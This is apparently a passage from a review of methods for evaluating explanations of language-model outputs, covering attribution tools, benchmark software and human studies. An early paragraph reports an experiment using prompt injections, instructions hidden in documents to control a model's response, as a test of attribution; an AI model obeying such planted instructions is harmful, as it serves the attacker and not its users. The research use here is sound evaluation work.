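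Both tests favour ContextCite somewhat because they remove sentences, which is also how it calculates its scores. More independent evidence comes from an experiment with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. When an attack works, researchers know what caused the response, much as Bastings and colleagues knew which symbols determined their labels. On Phi-3-mini, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-generated ones. On Llama 3, it did so for 90 of 91 attacks. The paper's summary gives a rate above 95%, which is true of all the attacks combined but not of those on Phi-3-mini alone.

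ContextCite was probably right in one case that looked like a failure. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The researchers then found that the model refused even without the planted text.

Real failures can occur when several sentences contain the same fact, because removing one has little effect and a linear formula cannot represent this well. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking each formula's predictions on a few shortened copies that were not used to fit it.

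### Influence that passes through earlier text

ContextCite can also miss a source when the model has already restated it. Suppose a document gives a man's birth year and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite explains the second sentence, it keeps the first in place. The model can then work out the age without the document, so ContextCite may not identify the document as a source.

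Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this problem with a method called CAGE. It scores how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated sentence. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the sentence about age depends 80% on the sentence about birth and 20% on the user's question, while the sentence about birth depends 90% on the document and 10% on the question. The document's share of the age sentence is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the question gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. If **A** is the matrix of direct shares and **I** the identity matrix, this formula adds up the influence along every path:

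$$\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1}$$

CAGE improved the results of several base methods by up to 40% on average, but Walker and Ewetz did not compare it with ContextCite. Because CAGE discards negative scores, it also hides any text that made a statement less likely. They present the method as a simplified way to trace influence, not as a description of the model's internal calculation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about pictures, where a detail in the image may affect the answer only through an earlier written step.

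Other work reduces the number of runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduced AT2, which learns from removal experiments how to combine a model's attention weights and can then score sources without further removals. *SelfCite* (2025) reports that ContextCite's average citation-quality score on five datasets was 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. A model trained on ContextCite's output to write its own citations scored 65.7 without repeating those runs for every answer. But citation scores generally reward text that supports a statement, so they don't show whether the trained model still identifies causes.

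### Following a claim through an agent's work

Indirect influence is a bigger problem for agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. A single pass of attribution gives the highest score to the preceding message, which only confirms that the booking has been cancelled. The agent's claim actually came from an earlier step, in which it combined the customer's illness with an insurance record.

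Tokengeist starts with the claim, finds up to three earlier messages that seem most relevant, and repeats the process for each one the agent wrote. It stops at messages from the user or the system's operator. When it reaches a tool's output, it continues from the agent's request for that output.

Tang and colleagues collected 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, used some to choose Tokengeist's settings, and tested it on the other 3,592. With attention scores from a Llama model, Tokengeist found 89.1% of the original sources in customer-service conversations about flights and shopping, while a single pass found 18.6%. The F1 score for links between messages was 52.5 with Tokengeist and 20.3 with a single pass. Part of the F1 improvement follows from the design, because the reference answers contain whole chains of links and a single pass reports only direct ones.

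The result also makes it harder to choose a base method. Tokengeist had F1 scores of 65–67 across four models with ContextCite and 66–73 with plain attention, which needs much less computation. On the customer-service conversations, AT2 beat plain attention for a Qwen model but lost to it for Llama. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found attention unreliable, but they measured changes in probability, whereas Tang and colleagues measured agreement with reference answers.

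Language models produced those reference answers. GPT-5.4 selected the claims, and it and three other models traced the sources. Three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100, and the final version followed a majority vote of the other three models. Tang and colleagues accept that their scores measure agreement with this standard, not with the model's actual causes. GPT-4.1 wrote the customer-service conversations, but the attention scores came from smaller models. Those scores can show where the information was available but are weak evidence about what GPT-4.1 used. In a further test, the smaller models wrote the agent's messages themselves, and Tokengeist still beat a single pass.

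### Why the usual measures need redefining

Measures such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency compare a model's output before and after a change to the input. It is clear whether a label has changed, but a summary's wording can change while its meaning stays the same, as when "The regulator suspended the firm's licence" becomes "The firm's licence was suspended by the regulator".

ContextCite avoids comparing two texts by measuring the probability of the original wording. But that probability can fall simply because the model now prefers a paraphrase. Suppose the original sentence about the licence and a paraphrase of it each have a probability of 0.02. After a source sentence is removed, the original falls to 0.005 and the paraphrase rises to 0.035. The model is as likely as before to report the suspension in one of these two ways, but the measured probability has fallen fourfold.

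The length of the generated passage also affects the measure. If removing a source lowers the logarithm of each word's probability by 0.1, the total fall is 0.5 for a five-word passage and 5 for a 50-word one. The source has the same effect on every word, but seems ten times as important in the longer passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring one generated sentence at a time. Dividing the total by the number of words would also help, though it could hide a strong effect on one important word, such as a name.

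Repeated runs take a lot of computation when texts are long. The Wikipedia articles in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' datasets had 166 sentences on average and as many as 872, so removing sentences one at a time would take hundreds of runs. They estimate that ContextCite with 32 copies takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the runs can happen in parallel and be reused for every statement in the response. Methods that use the model's internals also require time and memory. In a test on 1,000 examples, an approximation cut the running time of *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* from 520 to 375 seconds and its memory use from 47 to 39 gigabytes, with slightly worse scores.

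Human reference explanations are harder to reuse for generated text than for labels. A person's highlights for a positive film review can serve every classifier that labels the review. People can mark the sources or errors of a summary only after a model has written it, and the marks may not fit another model's summary. Researchers can instead test an automatic judge against human judgments and then apply it to new text. *CiteEval* (2025) did this for citations, and its GPT-4o-based judge agreed with human ratings substantially better than earlier automatic judges. Those ratings measure the quality of the citations, not whether the cited text influenced the model.

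### Explaining scores for translations

*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) produced one set of human explanations for machine-written text. Teams competing on the same data had to score translations without seeing a correct version and explain each score by marking the wrong words. The explanations were therefore about the scores, not about why the translation system chose its words.

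Three or four annotators rated each translation from 1 to 100 and highlighted the errors that kept it from a perfect score. In one Romanian sentence, Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians, but in the translation they pursue "Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". All three annotators marked "withdrawal", and two marked "Austria" and "in". The work cost about €4,000 and produced explanations for 3,355 translations in four language pairs. Agreement on the highlighted words was between 0.42 and 0.67. Annotators couldn't highlight a word missing from the translation, but they could mark the untranslated word in the original.

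Six teams took part. The table shows what share of the words annotators marked in the translation were among the system's k top-ranked words, where k is the number of words the annotators marked. NICT-Kyoto, the overall winner, trained its system on artificial examples of translation errors. IST-Unbabel used attention weights without training on individual words. The organisers supplied the LIME and random systems for comparison.

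| System | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| IST-Unbabel | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The systems' highlights differed much more than their scores for whole translations. For Romanian–English, those scores correlated with human ratings at 0.92 for NICT-Kyoto and 0.90 for the model that LIME explained, but NICT-Kyoto found almost twice as many of the marked words.

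Fomicheva and colleagues present this as a test of plausibility, and the results shouldn't count against LIME's faithfulness. LIME did worse than random on the two language pairs for which the scoring model had no training examples. The model's scores were also less accurate on those pairs, so it may have relied on irrelevant words, which LIME may have identified correctly. NICT-Kyoto's system learned to mark errors directly, so it could find a mistranslated word even if that word had little effect on its overall score. This helps a translator correct the text, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know why the scoring model gave a bad translation a high score.

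### Predicting summaries and medical advice

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's explanation predicts its other outputs, which avoids the need for human reference explanations. It extends the test that Chen, Zhong and colleagues had used for yes/no questions, such as whether penguins can fly. An explanation may narrow down what a summary will contain, even though nobody can predict the exact wording. Given the explanation that a summary should include the key event, a reader would expect the model's summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening ceremony to mention the ceremony.

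The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo break each explanation into small pieces of information and write new inputs to which the explanation should apply. The inputs were news articles for summaries and patients' questions for medical advice, where each piece was either a detail about the patient or a suggested action. Student annotators then checked whether the new input matched the explanation. If it did, precision was the share of the expected pieces that appeared in the model's new output. The annotators looked for the information rather than particular phrases, so the wording could differ.

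In the human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 for summaries when the explanation came before the output and 0.89 when it came after. For medical advice, it was 0.51 and 0.59. The researchers then used GPT-4 Turbo in place of the annotators to test three models on more examples, with these results:

| Model | Summaries: explanation before / after | Medical advice: explanation before / after |
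|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.48 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.46 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.66 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than decisions that depend on knowledge. For example, a small change in a patient's question can rightly change the advice. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to train less hard, but if they mention a new caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it. Limpijankit and colleagues also suggest that explaining first works well for summaries, but their human evaluation found the opposite, so this conclusion is less certain.

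The comparison between the tasks isn't quite fair either. The instructions for summaries required abstract explanations and warned against details from the article, while those for medical advice asked for specific symptoms and actions, and general statements are easier to satisfy. GPT-4 Turbo also split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and only 52 of its 90 new medical questions fully matched the explanation. To check the measure, the researchers told the model to follow its original explanation when answering the new inputs. Precision rose to 1.00, which suggests that faulty splitting doesn't fully explain the low medical scores.

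Precision has another weakness for generated text, because it measures whether predicted content appears in the output but ignores anything else the output contains. A summary that copied the whole article would contain every predicted piece and score perfectly, even if the explanation described the model as leaving out minor details. Including some predictions about what the model will omit would correct this.

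Neither this study nor the earlier one by Chen, Zhong and colleagues reports predictions made without explanations. Most readers would expect a news summary to mention the key event even without an explanation, so the results don't show that explanations help people predict summaries better, as the paper claims.

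## Software and benchmarks for comparing explanation methods

Most of the studies described so far used their own models, data and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Developers have built evaluation frameworks so that different teams can run the same tests. To compare two explanation methods fairly, a framework needs models to explain, texts to run them on, the methods themselves, and metrics. It also needs a rule for interpreting the results when the metrics disagree, which existing frameworks lack.

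### ERASER

ERASER, which DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019 and presented at ACL in 2020, was the first shared benchmark for explanations in NLP. They modelled it on GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks for measuring progress. ERASER puts seven English datasets into one format, with a text, a label and human highlights for each example. The datasets include film reviews, the sentence pairs from e-SNLI, the questions from CoS-E, and articles about clinical trials. The average text length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in the trial articles.

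Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, ERASER measures agreement with the human highlights. A phrase marked by a machine matches one marked by a person if the words they share make up more than half of the words they cover together. If a person marked "rare combination of entertainment" in the earlier film review, the machine phrase "combination of entertainment" would match, because the two share three of four words. "Combination of entertainment and education" would fail, with three of six words shared, even though it includes more of the reviewer's praise. For methods that score every word, another measure rewards higher scores on the words people marked.

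Different methods did better on the two kinds of measure. Attention weights agreed with people better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than attention on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues did not try to combine these results, so readers had to decide for themselves which method was better. They called their public table a "results board" instead of a leaderboard because they didn't want to favour any one metric. They also published the test answers, partly because they did not regard the choice of metrics as settled.

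ERASER covers only highlights and leaves out the written reasons in e-SNLI and CoS-E. All its tasks are classification, because it turns even the reading-comprehension questions into true-or-false judgements. It also uses an older kind of network for the two datasets whose texts are too long for BERT, so differences in results between datasets partly reflect different models.

### Quantus, ferret and Inseq

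Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) complained in *Quantus* that researchers kept inventing tests with different settings, which produced different or even contradictory results. Their software focuses on metrics for scoring explanations that another program has already calculated. The user supplies the explanations, a trained model, and some inputs and outputs, and a line of code returns the scores. They count 27 metrics in six categories, and at most two metrics in each of three other packages.

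| Category | Metrics | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 9 | Whether features with higher scores affect the output more |
| Localisation | 6 | Whether high scores fall inside a marked region, such as a box around an object |
| Robustness | 4 | Whether the explanation stays similar after small changes to the input |
| Complexity | 3 | Whether the explanation relies on few features |
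| Axiomatic | 3 | Whether the explanation has certain mathematical properties |
| Randomisation | 2 | Whether the explanation gets worse when the model or its labels are randomised |

Longo and colleagues named Quantus, which originated in work on images, as a tool to extend to other kinds of data. The sample test in the Quantus paper replaces pixels with black, which has no exact equivalent for words. According to a later description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, Quantus has more than 35 metrics and supports images, time series and tables, with NLP "next up".

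ferret was designed for text from the start. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, combined four explanation methods, six metrics and three datasets with human highlights. The user gives the name of a classifier on Hugging Face, a sentence and a label, and receives one table of word scores and another of metrics. The metrics include comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but ferret averages them over the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of words, while ERASER stops at 50%. The same explanation can therefore get two different comprehensiveness scores.

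Attanasio and colleagues demonstrate ferret on "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment model labelled positive with a probability of 0.92. SHAP attributed most of the prediction to the two uses of "great". It had the best comprehensiveness, 0.41, and the best sufficiency, 0.09. A variant of integrated gradients had the worst sufficiency, 1.00, but did best on a metric that compares the ranking of the word scores with the ranking of the effects of deleting each word in turn. It scored 0.52 on that metric, against 0.43 for SHAP.

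The disagreement seems to arise because ferret ignores words with negative scores when it calculates comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The variant of integrated gradients had given every word in the sentence a negative score, which left no words to delete or keep. Its sufficiency of 1.00 can't be a measured fall in probability, because the probability started at 0.92. The 1.00 is probably a default that the software returns for an empty highlight, but a user who saw only the table of metrics would take it for a measurement.

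*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) provides explanation methods for generated text, which neither Quantus nor ferret was built to handle. These include the contrastive methods that Yin and Neubig had proposed. With three lines of code, a user can load a model, choose a method and get a grid of scores showing how much each input word influenced each generated word.

In one of their examples for Inseq, Sarti and colleagues had a model translate 49 Turkish sentences of the form "He or she is a teacher" into English. Turkish uses the same pronoun for both sexes, and the model chose "she" only five times. They then checked whether the occupation word got higher scores in occupations dominated by one sex. Two gradient methods showed this pattern, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.22, but the correlation for integrated gradients was only 0.09. As Attanasio and colleagues point out, Inseq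 had no built-in metrics, so it couldn't be used to determine which method was right about the model.

### EvalxNLP

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) takes ferret's approach further. Dhaini had also led the interviews with 15 practitioners, some of whom asked for benchmarks. EvalxNLP has eight explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and a newer version of SHAP that accounts for interactions between words, such as "not" and "bad". It comes with film reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI as datasets, and users can add others, but only for classification.

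In EvalxNLP, the user chooses a model and either a single text or a whole dataset. The tool returns the words shaded by importance and a table of nine metrics. Four measure faithfulness, three measure agreement with human highlights, and two measure how much an explanation concentrates on a few words. A language model, by default Llama 3.3, then puts the scores into words. To reduce the risk that it invents reasons, Dhaini and colleagues tell it only to describe the scores, not to explain the classifier.

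They replaced ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the soft versions, citing evidence that removing whole words gives inaccurate results. The evidence for this choice is mixed. Chan and colleagues recommended the ordinary versions, and the soft versions were close to chance even in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, the paper that introduced them.

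Dhaini and colleagues tested all eight methods on film reviews. The table gives the rank of five of them on the four faithfulness metrics, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). AUC-TP and FAD both remove or mask the highest-scoring words step by step and measure how the model's performance falls. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the text with its activity on a neutral baseline.

| Method | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency | AUC-TP | FAD |
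|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| LIME | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| SHAP | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT is the most faithful method, "particularly on soft metrics", but their own results contradict this. DeepLIFT came first only on FAD, and its average rank over the four metrics was seventh of eight. AUC-TP and FAD ranked it at opposite ends, although they use nearly the same idea. Some of these ranks depend on small differences, since all eight AUC-TP scores were between 0.49 and 0.52, and the paper gives no margins of error. The mistake shows how easily a written summary can misdescribe a table of scores, which is a reason to check the sentences that EvalxNLP's language model writes.

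Twenty people tried EvalxNLP and rated it from 1 to 5 on ease of use, satisfaction and similar qualities. Average ratings were above 3 on every question. People with more NLP experience found the results easier to interpret but gave lower ratings on most other questions, which suggests that the tool suited specialists less well. Only 11 participants had used comparable software, so only they could judge whether EvalxNLP was an improvement. Dhaini and colleagues added the written summaries after the study and planned another round to test them. The study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand a classifier.

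### Interpreto

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which its developers demonstrated at ACL in 2026, handles both classification and generation. It provides ten methods for scoring words, four that alter the input and six that use gradients. The user loads a model from Hugging Face, chooses a method, supplies a text and says what to explain, which for a classifier is one or more labels. In one example, an emotion classifier labelled "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy, mainly because of "thrilled".

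For generated text, Poché and colleagues recommend producing the output first and then passing it to Interpreto. The user can then click on a generated word to see which earlier words influenced it most, instead of reading a whole grid. Interpreto can score word parts, words or sentences, so it can explain a one-line review or a long document.

Interpreto can also look for concepts, which are recurring patterns in a network's internal activity. It does so in four steps:

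1. Cut the network in two and record the activity at the cut for many texts.
2. Find patterns in that activity, using one of 15 techniques.
3. Label each pattern with the words that trigger it most strongly, or ask a language model for a label.
4. Estimate how much each pattern affects the output.

Poché and colleagues illustrate how this might help with a hypothetical developer whose emotion classifier keeps making mistakes even though the highlighted words look sensible. The concepts suggest that the model doesn't separate "fear" from "sadness", and the developer then discovers that two data sources number the emotions differently. The labels can be poor, however. In a real run on 100 news articles, the first ten labels included "Entity Names", "Entity References", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which hardly differ. Poché and colleagues say that when a concept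 makes no sense, users can't tell whether the model, the pattern or the label is at fault.

Interpreto offers more ways to produce explanations than to test them. It has only two metrics for word scores, insertion and deletion, which come from work on images and track the output as the program adds or removes the most important words. The concept tools have seven metrics, including an automated test of simulatability. Nothing in the package compares its explanations with human ones, and Poché and colleagues report no user study. They cite an aviation project as evidence that the software is useful in industry, but some of Interpreto's developers worked on that project.

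### Which requests the frameworks meet

Span extraction, which the table includes, means that a model answers a question by marking a passage in a text.

| Framework | Classification | Span extraction | Generation | Metrics for explanations | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | Yes | No | No | Yes | None |
| Quantus | Yes, mainly images | No | No | Yes | None |
| ferret | Yes | No | No | Yes | None |
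| Inseq | No | No | Yes | No | None |
| EvalxNLP | Yes | No | No | Yes | 20 people rated the software |
| Interpreto | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |

Interpreto comes closest to what practitioners asked for, since it both produces and scores explanations of generated text, but it has no human explanations. ERASER, ferret and EvalxNLP include human highlights but don't deal with generated text. No framework covers span extraction, though the HotpotQA leaderboard assesses answers of that kind on only one dataset. The largest gap is in tests with people, so a developer can get dozens of scores from this software without learning whether any of the explanations would help a reader.

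### Why a longer list of metrics does not settle the choice

Dembinsky and colleagues made the fullest inventory of metrics that need no human participants. They examined 1,459 articles, used 362 of them, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, 18 of which directly measure faithfulness. Twenty-five groups suit feature attributions, but only two have published support for free-text explanations. They think researchers could adapt another 15 for free text, though nobody has yet shown that the adapted versions would work.

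The review found no consensus on when or how to apply metrics, and few metrics have a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues advise users to start from the type of explanation and the quality that matters most, and to default to faithfulness when in doubt. They also recommend using several metrics with different settings and comparing explanations with random ones. They did not run the metrics against one another, so developers can use their inventory to find tests but not to decide which ones to trust.

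Adding metrics also gives developers more chances to find one that ranks their method first. If eight methods were equally good and nine metrics ranked them at random, any one method would have a 70% chance of coming first on at least one metric. With 41 metrics, the chance would be 99.6%. Real metrics overlap, so the true chances are lower, but the problem still appears in EvalxNLP's results, where five of the eight methods came first on at least one of the nine metrics.

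*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using varied metrics and reporting where they disagree, citing evidence that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. Following this advice makes selective reporting harder, but it doesn't tell developers what to do when faithfulness metrics conflict. Choosing the main metric before seeing results would help more. Developers would also have to choose its settings in advance, because Hedström and colleagues show that changing how a test replaces pixels can alter the ranking of methods.

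The choice of benchmark can also determine which method scores best. CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, tests whether methods can estimate how much a concept, such as food quality, affects a model's reading of a restaurant review. People rewrote the reviews to change one concept at a time, and the change in the model's output served as the correct answer. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, doubted that these rewritten reviews were a good enough standard. They instead specified how facts about an imaginary person depend on one another, then had GPT-4o write a text from those facts.

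One of the three datasets contains personal statements by job applicants. To find the effect of gender, the program changes the applicant's gender, updates the facts that depend on it, such as education, and has GPT-4o rewrite the statement with the same outline and background details. The difference between the model's predictions for the two statements is the reference answer. An explanation method does well if it estimates that difference closely, or at least ranks the effects of different changes correctly.

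On CEBaB, the best explanations came from asking a language model to rewrite the text and observing the change in output. On LIBERTy, that method got the order right 49% of the time on average, while a method that looked for a similar existing text with the changed concept reached 74%. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate how people edit short reviews.

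LIBERTy may also favour its winning method, which searches among texts from the same artificial process that supplies the correct answers and judges similarity with a network trained on such texts. The method's advantage might shrink on real job applications, whose authors didn't follow a known set of rules. A developer who consulted only one of the two benchmarks would choose a different method depending on which one it was.

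### One standard framework or a test for each part

Those who want a common framework have a good case. DeYoung and colleagues hoped that shared tasks would speed up progress on explanations, as GLUE had done for language understanding. Hedström and colleagues argue that one-sided and questionable tests may damage the field's credibility, and that common software makes results easier to reproduce. ERASER and ferret also strengthen the case, because they use the name "comprehensiveness" for different calculations.

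Sokol and Vogt think a single prescriptive formula is unlikely to work, because explanation systems have separate parts with different purposes. LIME, for example, divides a text into units, creates altered copies and fits a formula to the model's outputs. Another part then presents the scores to a reader. If moderators make poor decisions with LIME's highlights, a test of the whole system can't show whether the cause was unrealistic copies or confusing colours.

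They compare their proposal to software testing, in which engineers test each component alone, then groups of components, then the complete program, and finally whether it meets users' needs. For LIME, a team might first check that the altered copies are reasonable texts, then that the word scores predict the classifier's behaviour, and only then whether moderators decide better with the highlights. At every stage, the team would choose measures that suit the intended use. Testing in stages could also save money, because a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation would need only technical tests, while a new way of presenting explanations would need tests with people.

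Sokol and Vogt say that developers of counterfactual explanations can skip user studies because researchers have already tested this type thoroughly with people, but that assumption is doubtful. They also argue that results from user studies often don't carry over to new settings, so earlier studies may be weak evidence for a new use. The manifesto cited a survey in which most works on counterfactual explanations had no evaluation with people. The proposal also lacks the templates and protocols that a development team would need, which Sokol and Vogt leave to future work.

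The dispute is about how well results transfer from one setting to another. If the same method were best everywhere, one benchmark would be enough. In ERASER, LIME beat attention on both faithfulness measures across seven very different datasets, which is some evidence that results transfer. But plain gradients beat LIME on both measures for the clinical trial articles and lost to it on both for film reviews. Perhaps only large differences between methods transfer, and developers choosing between two respectable methods usually face a small one.

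The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hedström and colleagues also say that no metric suits every task and let users adapt the metrics they provide. A sensible compromise would standardise each metric's definition, its default settings and the random baseline, but leave the choice of metric to people who know how the explanations will be used.

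## Studies with people

Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether an explanation helps a reader, and they mainly use two designs. In one, participants predict the model's output. In the other, they make their own decisions with the model's help.

### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal ran prediction tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three people and tested ten others twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. Each test used either short film reviews that one network had labelled positive or negative, or personal records from which another had predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

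The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The new inputs had no explanations because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME explanations, for example, included the model's calculated probability. The counterfactual test, which used altered inputs, also had one round without explanations and one with them.

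The film-review network was right about 81% of the time, so participants could have predicted most of its outputs just by labelling the reviews correctly. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal made sure the network was wrong on half of the inputs, so that giving the true label every time would score only 50%.

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% for records. The table shows the change in their accuracy afterwards, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

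| Method | What participants saw | Film reviews | Personal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Scores for up to five words or facts | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | The most similar known example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that changes the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
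| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on personal records showed a clear improvement. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same predictions by type of test, the prototype method also helped in the counterfactual test, by 9.5 points. That makes two clear results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one on average. The experiment also doesn't show that the other methods failed. With about four tests for each combination of method and material, the margins of error are so wide that LIME could have raised accuracy on reviews by ten points without the researchers detecting it.

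Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. But by then participants had also seen the study examples twice and already answered the same questions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice contributed.

One of their examples suggests why explanations of text helped so little. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When the researchers changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the label became negative, but only 7 of 13 predictions of the new label were right. LIME had listed all three original words but given each a tiny weight, so the explanation gave no sign that changing them would matter.

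Explanations written by language models have not done much better in this kind of test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a related question, with or without its explanation. The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

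The paper describes this as an improvement in people's ability to predict the model's behavior. However, each figure comes from 700 predictions, so the improvement is 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Accuracy varied much more by type of question, from 36% to 82% without explanations. The rise in confidence is more striking, because the volunteers felt much surer of predictions that were hardly any better.

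### Deciding with the model's help

Few people need to predict a model's output as part of their work. More often, they use the model's advice to make a decision themselves, such as whether a post breaks the rules. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that such advice should be judged by whether the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone, which they call complementary performance.

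Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the model was generally much better at the task than the participants. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model's help 75%, and the model alone 87%. The explanations could improve decisions just by leading people to copy the model, and using the model alone would have been the most accurate option.

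Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as an average person. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from an American law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. Workers who judged reviews earned money for every correct answer and a bonus if they exceeded 90%. The model was right on 84% of the reviews, so copying it would not have earned the bonus.

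Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or a passage that a researcher had chosen. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Some explanations supported only the model's answer, while others also supported the second-ranked answer.

On beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when participants saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the answer. The pattern was similar on the other tasks. Working with the model helped, but explanations added no measurable benefit, even when a person had written or chosen them.

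On beer reviews and logic questions, the explanations made participants more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, highlights supporting the model's answer improved participants' accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants had learned to rely on the model less.

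Without the group that saw only the model's confidence, the researchers would have seen accuracy on beer reviews rise from 82% to 88% and might have credited the explanations. Explanations may still have benefits that a study of accuracy alone would miss. Calabrese and colleagues found that social media moderators decided faster with structured explanations.

### Explanations that persuade people to accept wrong answers

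Language models write fluent explanations whether or not their answers are correct, which could make the problem worse. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 adults in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half gave the wrong answer. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

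The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

When Theta's answers came without sources, explanations raised participants' agreement with its correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants accepted so many wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what participants would have guessed.

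In this experiment, explanations raised participants' accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. By those figures, explanations would lower overall accuracy only if Theta were wrong more than 70% of the time. But overall accuracy counts every error equally. One confidently held mistake about a medicine may do more harm than several extra correct answers can offset, and participants felt more confident in their answers when they had seen an explanation.

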